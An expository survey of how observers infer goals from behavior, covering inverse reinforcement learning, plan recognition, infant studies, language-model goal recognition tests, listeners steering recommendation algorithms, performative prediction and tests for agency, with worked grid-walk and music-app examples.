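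Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that observing behavior under two discount factors, or under two sets of rules for how actions affect what happens next, typically determines the reward up to a constant. The constant does not affect any decision in these models. The two conditions must differ in the right way, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact tests for whether two or three sets of behavior are enough. If no reward fits both sets of behavior, then the person's goal changed or some other assumption was wrong.

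These results are more encouraging than Magnac and Thesmar's, but they require the observer to know more, including the discount factors, which Rust could not learn from the bus data. The goal also has to stay the same from one set of conditions to the next. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers rewards that change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse, and shows that assuming only a few changes helps.

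### Goals and mistakes

All these methods assume that the person plans well, apart from some random variation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can learn without that assumption. They treat behavior as the product of a goal and a planner, which is the way a person turns goals into actions. Zurcher may have wanted reliable buses and planned well. But a manager who wanted breakdowns and always chose the plan that served his goal worst would have replaced the same engines in the same months, and so would a manager who had no goal and followed a fixed rule about mileage.

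Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not favor the first explanation. Reversing two signs turns a computer program that picks the best plan for reliable buses into one that picks the worst plan for breakdowns, so the two are about equally long. The fixed rule may be shorter than either. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake and cannot get them from any amount of behavior. Similarly, an observer of smokers who keep postponing the day they quit has to decide whether the smoking or the plan to quit expresses what they want.

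The argument is sound, but it applies to an observer who has only behavior and a preference for simple explanations. Rust also knew that Zurcher had decades of practice and a job to keep, so it is very unlikely that Zurcher chose the worst plan every month. Rust could also talk to him. Trusting Zurcher's answers requires a further assumption, because they too are behavior to interpret, but people make this assumption whenever they ask a colleague what he is trying to do, and they can often check the answer against the bills.

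Researchers have also begun to build particular mistakes into their models. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites several studies in which modeling a person's uncertainty or errors improved the estimate of their goal. Those studies assume the person behaves the same way throughout, whereas the 2026 paper addresses how to infer the goals of someone who is still learning. A new maintenance manager might replace engines too early because he does not yet know how long they last. An observer who assumed he already knew their lifespan would overestimate how much he minded breakdowns.

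## Reading a destination from the first steps of a walk

Rust had thousands of monthly decisions from which to infer what Harold Zurcher wanted. Someone watching a stranger cross town has only a few steps, and may need an answer before the stranger arrives. The observer can list the places where the stranger might be going and ask how well each one explains the steps so far. Computer scientists call this plan recognition, or goal recognition when they care only about the destination. Searching for an earlier event that set the stranger walking is unlikely to help, because the steps make sense only in relation to a place the stranger has not reached yet.

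### From plan libraries to planners

*Generalized Plan Recognition* (Kautz and Allen, 1986) shaped much of the early research. Its observer has a library of plans, which lists the actions in each larger activity, and looks for the smallest set of activities that accounts for everything the person did. Someone who boils water and takes pasta from a cupboard might be making tea and tidying up, but cooking dinner alone explains both actions. The weakness of this approach is that people may follow a plan that the library cannot produce, as the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) points out.

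Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the library with a planner, a program that finds the best plan for reaching a goal, such as the shortest route to a room. The observer supplies the starting situation, the possible actions and a list of candidate goals. For each goal, the planner finds the best plan overall and the best plan that includes the observed actions in the order they occurred. A goal stays on the list only if the two plans are equally good. In their example, someone starts in room A and may be going to room C, I or K. An observer sees the person go from A to B and later from F to G. Some shortest routes to I and K include both moves, but no shortest route to C does, so the method drops C.

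This rule assumes that people plan perfectly, so one wasted step can eliminate the true goal. The following year, Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* ranked the goals by probability instead. In their example, a walker wanders across a grid toward one of six destinations, A to F, and ends up at E. The path is so indirect that the earlier rule would have eliminated all six. The new method favors A, B and C for the first three steps, C and D after the seventh, and only E after the eleventh.

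### Three steps east

In a smaller example, a walker starts at (0, 0) on a square grid of streets and may be going to A at (6, 0), six blocks east, or B at (0, 6), six blocks north. Both are equally likely before the walk begins. The walker then goes three blocks east. The whole trip to A will still take 6 blocks, but the whole trip to B will now take 12, because the walker has to go three blocks back west.

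Suppose the odds of someone taking a route fall by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every two steps it wastes. If w(A) and w(B) are the steps wasted on the way to each destination, then

odds of A to B = (odds before the walk) × exp{[w(B) − w(A)] / 2}.

| Steps east so far | Whole trip if going to A | Whole trip if going to B | Odds of A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
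| 1 | 6 | 8 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

The penalty for wasted steps is an assumption about how carefully people choose their routes. If it took six wasted steps to lower the odds by a factor of e, three steps east would favor A by only 2.7 to 1. The observer should also use any knowledge of the walker's routine. If this person goes to B four days out of five, the 20 to 1 odds for A drop to 5 to 1.

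Ramírez and Geffner's own formula also depends on how easily the walker could have reached each goal without taking the observed steps. Avoiding those steps would lengthen the trip to A by two steps and shorten the trip to B by six. With the same penalty, this brings the odds to about 15 to 1.

The formula works less well when a goal has many equally short routes. A destination C at (6, 6), for example, has 924 shortest routes, and 84 of them, or one in eleven, start with three blocks east. A walker taking the shortest route to A has to start that way. If people pick evenly among the shortest routes, the three steps favor A over C by 11 to 1. Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives only about 1.5 to 1, because it compares the best route that includes the steps with the best route that does not, without counting how many there are of each. They acknowledge that this is an approximation, which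 works best when each goal has a single best route.

### A closed road

Now suppose the direct way north is closed and the nearest open street leading north is three blocks east. The shortest route to B then goes three blocks east, six north and three west. A walker who knows this will take the same first three steps to either destination, so those steps give no evidence about which one it is, and the odds go back to even.

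The walker's first steps depend on what they believe about the road. Someone who wrongly thinks the road is closed will also go east on the way to B. Someone who does not know about a real closure will start north toward B, so three steps east would still suggest that the destination is A. Ramírez and Geffner assume that the observer and the walker both know the starting situation completely. An observer who relies on this assumption can misread a walker who has different beliefs about the roads.

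Often the observer is unsure what the walker knows. Let q be the chance that the walker thinks the direct way is closed, and suppose it is the same for people going to A and to B. After three steps east, the odds of A to B are

1 / [q + (1 − q)/20].

The odds fall to 6.9 to 1 if q is 10%, about a third of what they were, and to 1.9 to 1 if q is 50%.

The observer can learn about the walker's belief, as well as the goal, from later steps. Suppose q is 10%, and the walker turns north after three blocks and eventually arrives at B. The route took 12 steps, which is the minimum for someone who thinks the direct way is closed but 6 more than necessary for someone who thinks it is open. The route is therefore 20 times as likely under the first belief, and the chance that the walker held that belief rises from 10% to 69%.

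### Infants and needless jumps

Infants may reason about routes in a similar way. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely and colleagues showed 12-month-olds a computer animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. They then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the small circle jumped as before than when it went straight to the large one, although the jump was familiar and the straight path was new. Psychologists usually treat longer looking as a sign of surprise. On this reading, the infants expected the circle to take the most direct route to its goal rather than repeat its earlier movement.

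Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, argues that infants take account of goals when they reason about actions, whereas several other theorists have proposed that they respond to simpler cues in the way things move. A later experiment by Csibra and colleagues, described by Wagner and Carey (2005) in *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events*, supports his view. Infants who saw a shape jump as it passed behind a screen seemed to infer that the screen hid a barrier, which they could not have worked out from a cue in the movement alone. But they might also have learned that things seldom jump when there is nothing to jump over, which would not require any idea of a goal.

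Even if infants reason about goals, they may not yet think about beliefs. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) illustrates the difference with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road: to get to the other side, or because it wanted to be there. The paper argues that infants start with the first kind, which mentions no state of mind. An observer limited to that kind could explain why a walker goes around a closed road, but not the route of a walker who is wrong about whether the road is closed. According to Liu and Spelke (2016), children explain actions by beliefs and desires by the age of five, assuming that people plan to get the best result they can. How this ability begins is still an open question.

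### People's guesses about a moving dot

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether adults reason as the walker example suggests. Sixteen participants at MIT watched a dot move through a simple maze. The instructions described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of three places, marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap the alien could use. After each of 99 partial paths, participants rated how likely each destination was.

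Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with the results of four models. They illustrate the differences with a woman who is walking down a street, then suddenly turns and runs the other way. A model in which she has one fixed goal can explain the turn only as an erratic step. Another model lets her change her mind about where she is going. A third allows subgoals, so she might have stopped to post a letter before going on to her main destination. The simplest model involves no planning and infers her goal from the direction of her latest step.

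Two further experiments used different tasks. In one, participants saw a longer path and judged what the alien had wanted at an earlier point. In the other, 23 participants watched an alien make up to four complete trips and predicted its route from a new starting place. The correlations between the models and people's judgments were these:

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal, in hindsight | Route from a new start |
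|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goals that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goals with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the best planning model performed only slightly better than the rule that uses only the latest step. The two gave similar results on most paths, since people usually move toward what they want. They differed when the latest steps fitted A and B equally well but the earlier ones did not. In one case, the alien went around a wall although it could have taken a shortcut to B through a gap. Participants then rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule made them about equally likely. When the wall had no gap, participants did not count the same moves in the same order against B, because the alien had no shortcut to take.

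The prediction task gives stronger evidence that people think about plans. Participants expected an alien to make a detour from a new starting place if it had passed through the same out-of-the-way point on earlier trips. This expectation was stronger when the detours had been long and when the alien had reached that point from several directions. A rule about the latest step would not naturally produce these predictions.

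No single model matched people's judgments best in all three experiments, so the theory has some freedom to fit whatever people do. Baker and colleagues answer that, in each experiment, the model that best matched people's judgments also best explained the aliens' paths, so participants may have chosen a sensible kind of goal for each task. The high correlations measure agreement with people, who could all be wrong about an alien's goal. In the models, the alien knows the whole maze, which leaves out the difficulty that the closed road creates.

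### Mistaken beliefs and failed plans

In 2011 two groups dropped that assumption. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum published a model that infers beliefs and desires together, and Ramírez and Geffner extended their own earlier method to people who cannot observe everything that matters to their plans. The principle is the same as in the walker example, but the observer scores each combination of a destination and a belief about the road instead of only A and B.

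People may also fail to think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who considers a limited number of possibilities, starts to act on a partial plan, and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. One test uses a maze with colored gems behind locked doors, where each key works only once. A player who wants the blue gem might use their last key on the first door and then find a second locked door.

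Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method cannot identify the goal after such a mistake, because it assumes that the player can still reach the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method can, because opening the first door made sense to someone who had not looked beyond it. In a pilot study of the second method, eight people guessed the player's goal on ten paths, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. Its answers correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a form of inverse reinforcement learning that assumes people know the best complete plan but sometimes make mistakes in carrying it out.

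Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested whether their method could identify people's actual goals, using 30 paths from each of five people. Given the first three quarters of a path, it ranked the right one of three gems first 79% of the time. In a puzzle where people stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words, it ranked the right word first 73% of the time. Both figures are well above chance, but five people are too few to show how well the method would work in general.

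### Goals that are not on the list

These methods can be confident in the wrong goal when the true goal is not on the list of candidates. Suppose there is a café at (3, 0). An observer who considers only A and B will be 95% sure of A when the walker reaches the café door. If the café had been listed and considered as likely as A and B at the start, the café and A would each have a probability of 49%. According to *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020), most research that uses planners starts from a given list of candidates. One exception is a program by Pattison and Long, which infers the goal from the starting situation, the possible actions and what the person does.

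Baker and colleagues point out that an observer can explain any path perfectly by adding enough subgoals, one for each small deviation. They therefore give complicated goals a lower prior probability, so that inferring a subgoal requires evidence such as repeated detours to the same place.

Habit can mislead the observer even when the list is complete. A man who walks to work at A every weekday may set off east on a Saturday even though he means to visit a friend at B. His first steps show where he usually goes. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) argues that realistic methods need to capture conventions and things people do without much thought. An observer who could block the usual street might learn more. Someone who wants to reach A will look for another way there, but someone walking out of habit may stop, remember the friend and turn north.

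A walker can also mislead the observer on purpose. Someone going to B who wants a pursuer to wait at A can take three steps east and turn back once out of sight. This adds six steps to the walk, and the usual calculation treats those wasted steps as evidence against B, as the walker intends. If the pursuer thinks that one in ten people bound for B would try this, the odds of A fall from 20:1 to 6.9:1, the same as when there was a 10% chance that the walker believed the road was closed.

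The same reasoning can help someone make a goal obvious. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström describe a way for robots to choose plans that best distinguish their real goal from the alternatives an observer might consider. In the town with destinations A and C, a robot going to A would walk straight east, while one going to C would do better to start north, since that would waste steps on the way to A. Reversing the calculation's aim would give a plan that hides the goal for as long as possible.

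### How well AI systems recognize goals

Researchers have recently tested whether language models can do this without a planner. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, gave models a list of candidate goals and some of the actions in a plan, such as moving blocks or delivering packages. They compared the models with an older method based on landmarks, which are actions that anyone pursuing a given goal must take. That method simply favors the goal with the largest share of its landmarks among the observed actions. The answers included the true goal this often:

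| Share of actions seen | Landmark method | GPT-OSS | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% |

The scoring makes GPT-OSS, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, seem to do best when it has seen little, because an answer could name several goals tied for first place and still count as correct. With 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS named 4.9 goals on average, and the landmark method named 1.3. When the credit for a correct answer is divided among the goals named, GPT-OSS scores 28% and the landmark method 39%. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from seeing the whole plan, so it probably relied on general ideas about which goals are likely.

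GPT-OSS sometimes mistook a situation partway through a plan for the final one. This is like seeing the walker at (3, 0) and concluding that the goal was to stand on that corner. The models also had to score the goals before explaining their reasoning, and Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether explaining first would help. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4. The plans came from standard planning problems, not from people.

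Other systems combine a language model with inverse planning. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot builds something with a human partner who sees the construction from another side and has a private target. For each possible target, a language model predicts what the partner would do. The robot compares these predictions with what the partner did and updates the probability of each target. This avoids computing a best plan for every target, but the robot's estimate depends on how well the language model predicts people. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) instead uses language to build a model of a rational person for the situation at hand.

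Some evidence suggests that the combination helps. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) tests such a system on 300 scenarios in which someone searches an apartment for an object. The system was more accurate overall than GPT-4 alone and the other text-based methods tested. Its advantage was clearest on questions where the person's beliefs had changed during the search, where an observer who ignores beliefs should do worst. *UserHarness* (2026) similarly instructs a language model to track what each person has seen and to assume that people act on what they believe, not on facts hidden from them.

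Early prediction is still difficult. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), the best of four trained models predicted the right goal 14% of the time when given a tenth of a path, 36% when given half and 56% at the end. It did about as well with agents outside its training data. These figures are not comparable with those for GPT-OSS, because the tasks differ and this model was required to predict a single goal.

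All these tests are limited as measures of how well such systems understand people. Few of them use real people whose goals the researchers know, and a system that agrees with human guesses may only be making the same mistakes people make. In a better test, researchers would ask people to write down their destination before they set off, and tell only some of them that a road is closed.

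## Listeners who choose songs to steer their recommendations

A walker who sets off toward A to mislead a pursuer is acting on a guess about how the pursuer reasons. People who use music and video services often do something similar, though usually for friendlier reasons. They know that a program uses what they play to choose what to offer next. A click may therefore be a reaction to the previous song, an attempt to change the songs that follow, or both.

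### What listeners did when told how an algorithm worked

Designers of recommendation programs commonly assume that a person's response to a song depends on the song and not on the program that picked it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with their own music player. They recruited 750 people online and analyzed the behavior of 657, excluding those who had technical trouble, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart any song. The player chose popular songs at random regardless of what the listener did, so better recommendations could not explain any difference in behavior between groups.

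At the start, the researchers told about half the listeners that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the others that the study was about what music people in general like. Before the second session, they randomly divided the listeners into three groups. They told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. They told the third group nothing about the algorithm and asked them to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora.

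| What listeners heard | Compared with | Change in songs liked or disliked | Average time per song |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm watches likes and dislikes | No information | +2.9 | No clear change |
| The algorithm watches listening time | No information | −3.0 | No clear change |
| You will get personal recommendations | The study is about general tastes | +3.6 | Shorter |

Listeners who were told about likes and dislikes liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time. Someone using listening time to steer recommendations would stay longer on some songs and leave others sooner, so the times should become more spread out even if the average stayed the same. Times were somewhat more spread out in the group told about listening time, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Listeners who expected recommendations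 also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. Cen and colleagues think these listeners were moving through songs quickly to give the algorithm more to learn from, giving up some enjoyment to do so.

The main results add likes and dislikes together, so they do not show whether listeners became more generous or more critical. People may also have pressed the buttons just because the instructions mentioned them. Cen and colleagues reply that listeners who were told about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less, although their instructions did not mention those buttons. The promise of recommendations also increased clicks on other controls, such as pause, which none of the instructions mentioned. This answers the worry about hints well, but the promise might have made people more interested in the session without making them plan ahead. The promise added 4.7 likes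 and dislikes among people who often used music services and only 1.5 among those who rarely did, which favors planning because frequent users presumably care more about good recommendations.

Afterward, the researchers asked whether people ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% described clearly doing so, though that figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers and its totals varied a lot between attempts. One listener hated a Blink-182 song in the experiment but gave it a thumbs-up because they loved the band and wanted more punk. Another sometimes held back a thumbs-up from a song they liked, to avoid a feed full of similar artists.

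### Skipping a song she enjoys

Cen and colleagues call a listener naive if she picks whatever response b gives her the most enjoyment from the present song z, written U(z, b). A strategic listener instead maximises the expected total over T songs,

E[U(z₁, b₁) + U(z₂, b₂) + … + U(z_T, b_T)],

and takes into account that her response to one song affects which songs follow.

Suppose Nora gets 2 units of enjoyment from a ballad, 3 from a rock song and none from a song she skips. Her app starts a ballad and will then choose ten more songs, all of which she will hear to the end. Eight of the ten will be ballads if she listens to this one, but only two will be if she skips it.

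| | Present song | Next ten songs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora plays the ballad | 2 | 8 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 22 | 24 |
| Nora skips the ballad | 0 | 2 × 2 + 8 × 3 = 28 | 28 |

A listener who likes ballads two-thirds as much as rock skips a ballad to steer her recommendations. An app that models her as a naive listener will assign ballads a negative value. A listener who dislikes ballads would also have skipped the song, so the app cannot determine from the skip which kind of listener she is.

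Her choice depends on how many more songs she will hear. Skipping the ballad raises her average enjoyment of each later song from 2.2 to 2.8, which makes up for missing it only if at least four more songs follow, so with three left she would play it. Her choice also depends on what she thinks the app records. If she believed that it learned only from likes, she would play the ballad without pressing the like button, and her total enjoyment would be 30.

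The skip gets Nora more rock, as she wanted. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) show that such steering can help a platform as long as its algorithm stays the same and its interests are close enough to the user's. Problems arise when the platform uses the same data for something else. Suppose the app adds a private mode in which nothing affects later recommendations. A model fitted to Nora's old skips predicts that she will skip every ballad there, but she will play them all. This is the Lucas critique applied to an algorithm instead of a tax policy, because a model of Nora's preferences fitted under one algorithm can fail under the next.

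A platform could make the same mistake when it compares two algorithms. People may press "like" more often under the new one because they like its choices less and are working harder to correct them, but the platform could easily conclude that they prefer its choices.

Platforms could respond by measuring behavior that users don't know is tracked, such as how fast they scroll. Cen and colleagues warn that this works only until users find out and start to scroll strategically too. They suggest removing the reason to steer, for example by offering a choice of algorithms or better ways to give feedback. If Nora could ask directly for fewer ballads, she could enjoy the one that was playing. Cen and colleagues' mathematical results assume that users know exactly how the platform's algorithm works, which is rarely true. But Nora only needs to believe that skips matter, and she would behave the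 same way even if they didn't.

### When predictions change the data

Machine-learning researchers study a broader version of this problem, called performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it is supposed to predict. Let θ be the model and D(θ) the distribution of data that people produce while it is in use. Researchers call D the distribution map. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes the map's sensitivity and the performative stability of a model. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that people produce in response to it.

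For example, suppose another listener would play 12 ballads a week if nobody recorded them. For each ballad a week that the app predicts, she plays half a ballad fewer, to discourage it. If the prediction is θ, she plays

12 − 0.5θ.

An app that starts by predicting 12 sees her play 6. It retrains on this and predicts 6, and she plays 9. Later predictions are 9, 7.5 and 8.25, and they settle at 8. She then plays 8 every week, as predicted, but she would play 12 if the app were not learning from her. A stable model can therefore predict her behavior perfectly and still be wrong about her taste.

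Retraining settles here because the listener responds only moderately. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) simulates a similar case, in which the average of the data is ε times the model's estimate. Convergence there requires ε to be less than 1. If the listener cut back by 1.5 ballads for each one predicted, every retraining would overshoot by more than the last.

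*Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that the distribution map does not specify any mechanism for why people respond. The formula could be the same whether the listener is steering the app or has grown tired of ballads because the app played her so many. The framework does assume that the map has no memory, so that the same model always produces the same data. That is doubtful for someone who is still working out how an app behaves.

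Researchers also have to find the map from models to listener behavior. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), they can deploy different models and record what happens, or assume a mathematical form for the map. With a good enough map, a platform could predict what the listener would do under a new model without knowing why. But to learn whether she likes ballads, it would have to determine whether she was steering her recommendations or was just bored.

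### The mouse and the cheese

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) suggests a test for whether an action aims at a result. It defines an agent as, roughly, a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to make a profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

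Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slides the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

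If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Changing p or q changes the best choice:

| Chance of going the chosen way (p) | Chance the cheese is on the right (q) | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

In every row, the mouse chooses, then lands on a square, then finds cheese or doesn't. A mouse that habitually runs right would leave the same record in the original setting as one that wants cheese. To tell them apart, an experimenter can put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and give the mouse enough trials to notice. The mouse that wants cheese will start to go left.

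Moving the cheese once, without warning, would reveal nothing, because both mice would still go right. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish interventions that an agent can take into account when it forms its decision rule from those that come too late. They draw a graph with separate points for events and for the rules that govern them. The events form a chain:

choice → position → cheese.

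Each event also has a rule. The rule for position is the slipperiness of the ice, p. The rule for cheese is its usual location, q, and the rule for choice is the mouse's decision rule. Between the rules, the arrows are

rule for position → rule for choice ← rule for cheese.

These arrows run against the order of events. The choice comes before the cheese, but the rule for where the cheese will be affects the rule for choosing. An experimenter detects this anticipation by changing the rules one at a time, not by looking at the order of events.

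The graph can also show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter makes the reward independent of where the mouse lands, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. It does adapt when the cheese moves, as long as its choice still affects where it lands. Kenton and colleagues mark arrows like the one from the cheese rule as signs of a goal, and their procedure uses them to identify both the decision and its purpose.

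### Changing what listeners believe

A listener's like leads to a recommendation, which leads to the enjoyment of a song. The algorithm is the rule that connects likes to recommendations. Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to test because an experimenter can tell them that their actions now have different consequences. Telling listeners that an algorithm will give more weight to likes is roughly this kind of intervention. The match is rough because the songs in the sessions remained random, so only the listeners' belief about the rule changed, but that belief is what matters for learning about their aims.

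If listeners in the experiment pressed "like" to improve their own recommendations, then being told what the algorithm tracks should have had less effect on those who did not expect any. Cen and colleagues looked for such a difference, found no strong evidence of one and called this surprising. The experiment therefore shows that listeners adapt to what they believe about an algorithm and do more when they expect recommendations, but not that they adapted for the sake of those recommendations. Listeners who expected none may have wanted to help the study measure general tastes, or may have brought habits from Spotify. The study also used six combinations of instructions, so it may have been too small to detect the difference.

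The same test can apply to the recommender. Some researchers had proposed rewarding it for the clicks that a user model predicts, instead of real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often build such a model from past clicks. If people responded differently to what they saw, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the recommender's choices. The recommender could then still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

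### Slow learners, fixed habits and impossible experiments

An experimenter has to wait until the subject has finished learning, which Kenton and colleagues say would strictly take infinitely many trials. If a mouse needs 200 trials to notice that the cheese has moved, an experimenter who stops after 20 will think it is acting out of habit. Telling people about a change is faster, but they have to understand and believe it.

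Habits cause a different problem, because a listener who learned years ago to skip embarrassing songs to steer her recommendations may keep skipping them in a private mode, where it serves no purpose. She would fail the test today, so the experimenter would have to study how she formed the habit. Similarly, a thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because it would not adapt if someone turned the heater into a cooler. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as one, because its designers would have built it differently had they known.

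Often nobody can make the necessary change. A researcher can tell people something new about a music app, but cannot change how interest rates affect inflation to see whether a central bank would set rates differently. The procedure for recovering a complete graph also assumes that agents always choose the best available rule, which excludes listeners who misjudge an algorithm. The result also depends on what the experimenter measures. If the graph leaves out the cheese, the procedure will label position as the mouse's goal. Similarly, a researcher who recorded recommendations but not enjoyment could conclude that people want recommendations for their own sake.

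*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the procedure finds an agent when the graph includes points for the rules but not when it leaves them out, even though the two graphs describe essentially the same system. It also objects to the yes-or-no answer and proposes a measure of degree instead. Such a measure seems better suited to listeners, who may choose one song for pleasure and the next to steer their recommendations.

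### Inferring goals from computer use

Newer programs are designed to infer what people want from nearly everything they do on a computer. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes one that turns screenshots, emails and other records into statements about a person, each with a level of confidence. After processing a wedding invitation, for example, it might assign full confidence to the statement that the user is invited and 0.4 to the statement that the user needs to buy or rent a suit. The 0.4 statement is a guess about a goal based on an event that has not happened yet, much as in inverse planning.

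Eighteen people let the program read their last 200 emails and then judged a sample of its statements. They rated 76% accurate, including all the statements with the highest confidence. Simpler versions that could not look up earlier statements were about as accurate, at 73% and 74%. When five people let the program watch their screens for five days, they rated 79% of the sampled statements accurate.

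Shaikh and colleagues also checked the confidence levels with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better. The score was 0.17 for emails and 0.28 for screens. Giving every statement 50% confidence would score 0.25, so the levels in the screen study were poor as probabilities, mainly because the program assigned too little confidence to true statements. The accuracy figures also include easy statements, such as where someone works, so they do not measure how often the program gets a person's aims right.

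Neither study tested whether people changed their behavior because the program was monitoring them. The emails in one study were already in people's inboxes, which left little room to steer. In the screen study, all five participants knew about the program, so there was no comparison group. One participant wondered at first whether to be careful, but stopped worrying after a day. The program also made mistakes unrelated to steering, such as treating a phishing email as evidence of one participant's interests, with fairly high confidence.

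Other programs predict actions or sort them into tasks. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) trained a model called LongNAP on a month of phone use by 20 people. Given 16 recent actions, it predicts the next eight. A language model compared the predictions with what people did and judged 17.1% of them to be mostly right, or 25.9% when LongNAP was most confident. That accuracy is respectable given how many things a person might do next, but a program can predict a habit without identifying its purpose.

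Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, describe a program that works out which tasks a person was doing and the steps in each. To test it, they shuffled together pieces of recordings of people doing known tasks, with up to 15 tasks in one sequence. The program's grouping of activities scored 0.974, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It also recovered 74.9% of the steps people took, compared with 30.3% for the best earlier method. Real tasks probably overlap more than these shuffled recordings did, which would make them harder to separate.

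The program checks the screen after each action only to see what changed, and does not use later events to infer the intention behind the action. This prevents some false explanations, but the program may also miss preparation for something that has not yet appeared on the screen. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a record shows the strategy a person used but not the alternatives they rejected. An observer often needs those alternatives to tell one goal from another.

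Google researchers have reduced the computing power this kind of inference needs. In *Small Models, Big Results*, Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025) had a small model summarize each action and then infer the user's intent from the summaries. The model can run on a phone, and it did better than large models that didn't use this method.

None of the accuracy figures for these programs comes from a test that varied what people believed about how their records would be used. This matters little for LongNAP so far, because the phone records date from 2021 and their owners could not have been trying to influence a model that did not yet exist, though they may have been steering the apps on their phones. But Shaikh and colleagues have also released a simple assistant that carries out the actions LongNAP predicts, and they warn that someone who habitually procrastinates may not want a program that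 helps them do it. If such an assistant kept opening videos for a student when she meant to write, she might start opening her essay just to change what it predicts, and her record would then show more interest in writing than she had.
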